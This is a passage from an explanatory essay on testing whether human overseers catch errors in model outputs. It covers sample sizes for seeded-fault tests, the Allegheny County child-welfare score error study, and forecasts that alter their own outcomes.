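$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[h_1(1-h_1)+h_2(1-h_2)]}{(h_1-h_2)^2}$$

For 60% and 40%, this gives 94 faults per group, and a slightly more exact formula gives 97. At one seeded fault a day, each group would take more than three months.

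The grid operator expects a larger gap, with overseers catching 60% of model B's faults and 20% of model A's, and 20 faults per model would be enough to detect it. But detecting a gap isn't enough to justify choosing model B, because the two models tie when the gap is 20 points. The operator needs to know that the gap is larger than that. The expected gap of 40 points is only 20 points above the tie, so the denominator in the formula is 0.2 instead of 0.4, and the operator needs about 78 faults per model.

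All these calculations assume that each fault is an independent test. If a few people review them all, the results depend heavily on who those people are. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of faults by:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of faults each overseer reviews, and $\rho$ measures how alike one person's results are. If $\rho$ is 0.1, 100 faults divided among 20 overseers give as much information as about 71 independent ones, but divided among five overseers they give only as much as about 34. With five overseers, the equivalent number can't exceed 50 however many faults they review, because extra faults add information only about those five people.

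This matters less if the same five people will do the job for years. Testing the same overseers on both models also helps, because a careful overseer then raises both hit rates. Half should start with model A and half with model B, so that practice doesn't favour either model.

Judging individuals takes even more data than judging a group. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining results until the sample is large enough, drawing on a large library of representative threats, and accounting for each image's difficulty. If an overseer catches 6 of 10 faults, the 95% interval for their detection rate is roughly 30% to 90%, which is too wide to justify a bonus or a warning.

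### A real error in child-welfare scores

Faulty risk scores in Allegheny County, which Green discusses in his critique of oversight rules, provided a test of human oversight that nobody could ethically run on purpose. Hotline staff there decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20 according to the risk to the children. The county later discovered that a fault had corrupted some of the inputs, for example by wrongly returning zeros from database queries, so staff had seen some incorrect scores.

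De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those staff had seen. Their analysis covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

Staff paid attention to the tool but didn't follow it blindly. The share of reports they investigated in the highest-risk category rose from 58% before its introduction to 71% afterwards. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, and only about 30% of the others. In the highest-risk category, they investigated about the same share of reports whatever the displayed score was.

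Staff were less successful at resisting scores that were too high. The tool labelled the highest-risk reports as mandatory investigations, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to reject one. They investigated 66% of all reports with this label and 57% of those that had it by mistake, a modest difference. Mistakenly high scores below this level made little difference to their decisions.

The later investigations suggest that staff were right to investigate reports whose displayed scores were too low. Among investigated cases with displayed scores between 11 and 15, social workers offered services in more than half of those whose score was too low, but in only 15% of the others.

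De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff coped well because they had heard the call, could look up the original records, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. If so, the grid operator should give overseers direct access to the weather data and have them practise forecasting without the model. People hired after a tool is introduced may never get to practise without it, and the study couldn't test whether they would do as well.

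The study is strong evidence about real decisions by trained staff, but weaker evidence that they detected errors. A staff member who relied mostly on the call and the records would investigate the underestimated cases without noticing that the score was wrong. Many of the errors were also small. Information about some families had changed since the call, which accounts for some of the differences between the displayed and recalculated scores, so the recalculated score isn't a perfect standard. Nobody varied the working conditions, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

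### What forecasting makes easier

Demand forecasting produces a test like this every day if the operator logs model B's original forecast before anyone changes it. The operator can use the same log to calculate the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and forecast value added.

With five real faults a day, the operator would collect 100 in 20 days, much faster than by seeding one fault a day, and the faults would be realistic. But real faults tend to come in groups, and some are impossible to catch in advance. If a steelworks closes without warning at noon, nothing on the previous afternoon's screen would have revealed that the forecast was faulty. The highest possible hit rate on real faults is therefore below 100%, and nobody knows exactly what it is.

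Seeding faults guarantees that overseers have something to find, and it is the only way to test them on dangerous faults that haven't happened yet. An operator with a good log should mostly rely on real faults and save seeded ones for rare events, such as a nationwide failure of the weather feed.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

The log becomes less reliable when people act on a forecast and change the outcome. Suppose model B forecasts demand of 1,100 MW in a region that can supply only 1,050 MW. The operator pays factories to use 80 MW less, and demand turns out to be 1,020 MW. The forecast appears to be 80 MW too high, although demand would have been exactly 1,100 MW without the payments. An overseer who had wrongly lowered the forecast to 1,020 MW would appear to have corrected it perfectly.

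The operator can add the 80 MW back to measured demand before scoring the forecast. This works if the operator knows how much the factories cut, but a factory that had planned to close that day anyway may claim payment for a reduction it didn't make.

Social services often have no such figure to add back. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that a prediction in use is part of an intervention, because it changes what decision-makers do and what then happens to people. One of their examples is a data-based advising programme at Georgia State University, which raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial. When a programme like this keeps a student from dropping out, a correct warning looks like a false alarm, as does a correct warning of an illness that doctors then prevent.

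Decisions can also hide outcomes. A bank that rejects a loan application never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. In Allegheny County, the tool predicts, among other outcomes, whether a child will be removed from home after an investigation, which depends partly on whether staff decide to investigate.

An organisation could deal with some of these problems by randomly assigning cases to be handled with or without human review and comparing the results for the people affected. Such a trial measures the effect of the whole arrangement, so the organisation still needs a log to explain that effect. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot that gave randomly selected caseworkers a tool recommending programmes for job seekers. The caseworkers largely ignored it, but somebody who looked only at employment figures might have concluded that the recommendations were bad.

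Overrides are also hard to score when outcomes arrive late. A lender predicting whether a borrower will default within two years can't score today's override until the two years are over, and by then it may have replaced the model. It could use missed payments in the first three months as an early sign, but some borrowers miss a payment and recover, while others pay on time for a year and then default.

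Seeded faults are most useful in cases like these, because the tester already knows what the error is. A lender could add a zero to an applicant's income in a test file and find out the same day whether the reviewer noticed. This would test whether reviewers catch data errors, but not whether they can tell which borrowers will repay.
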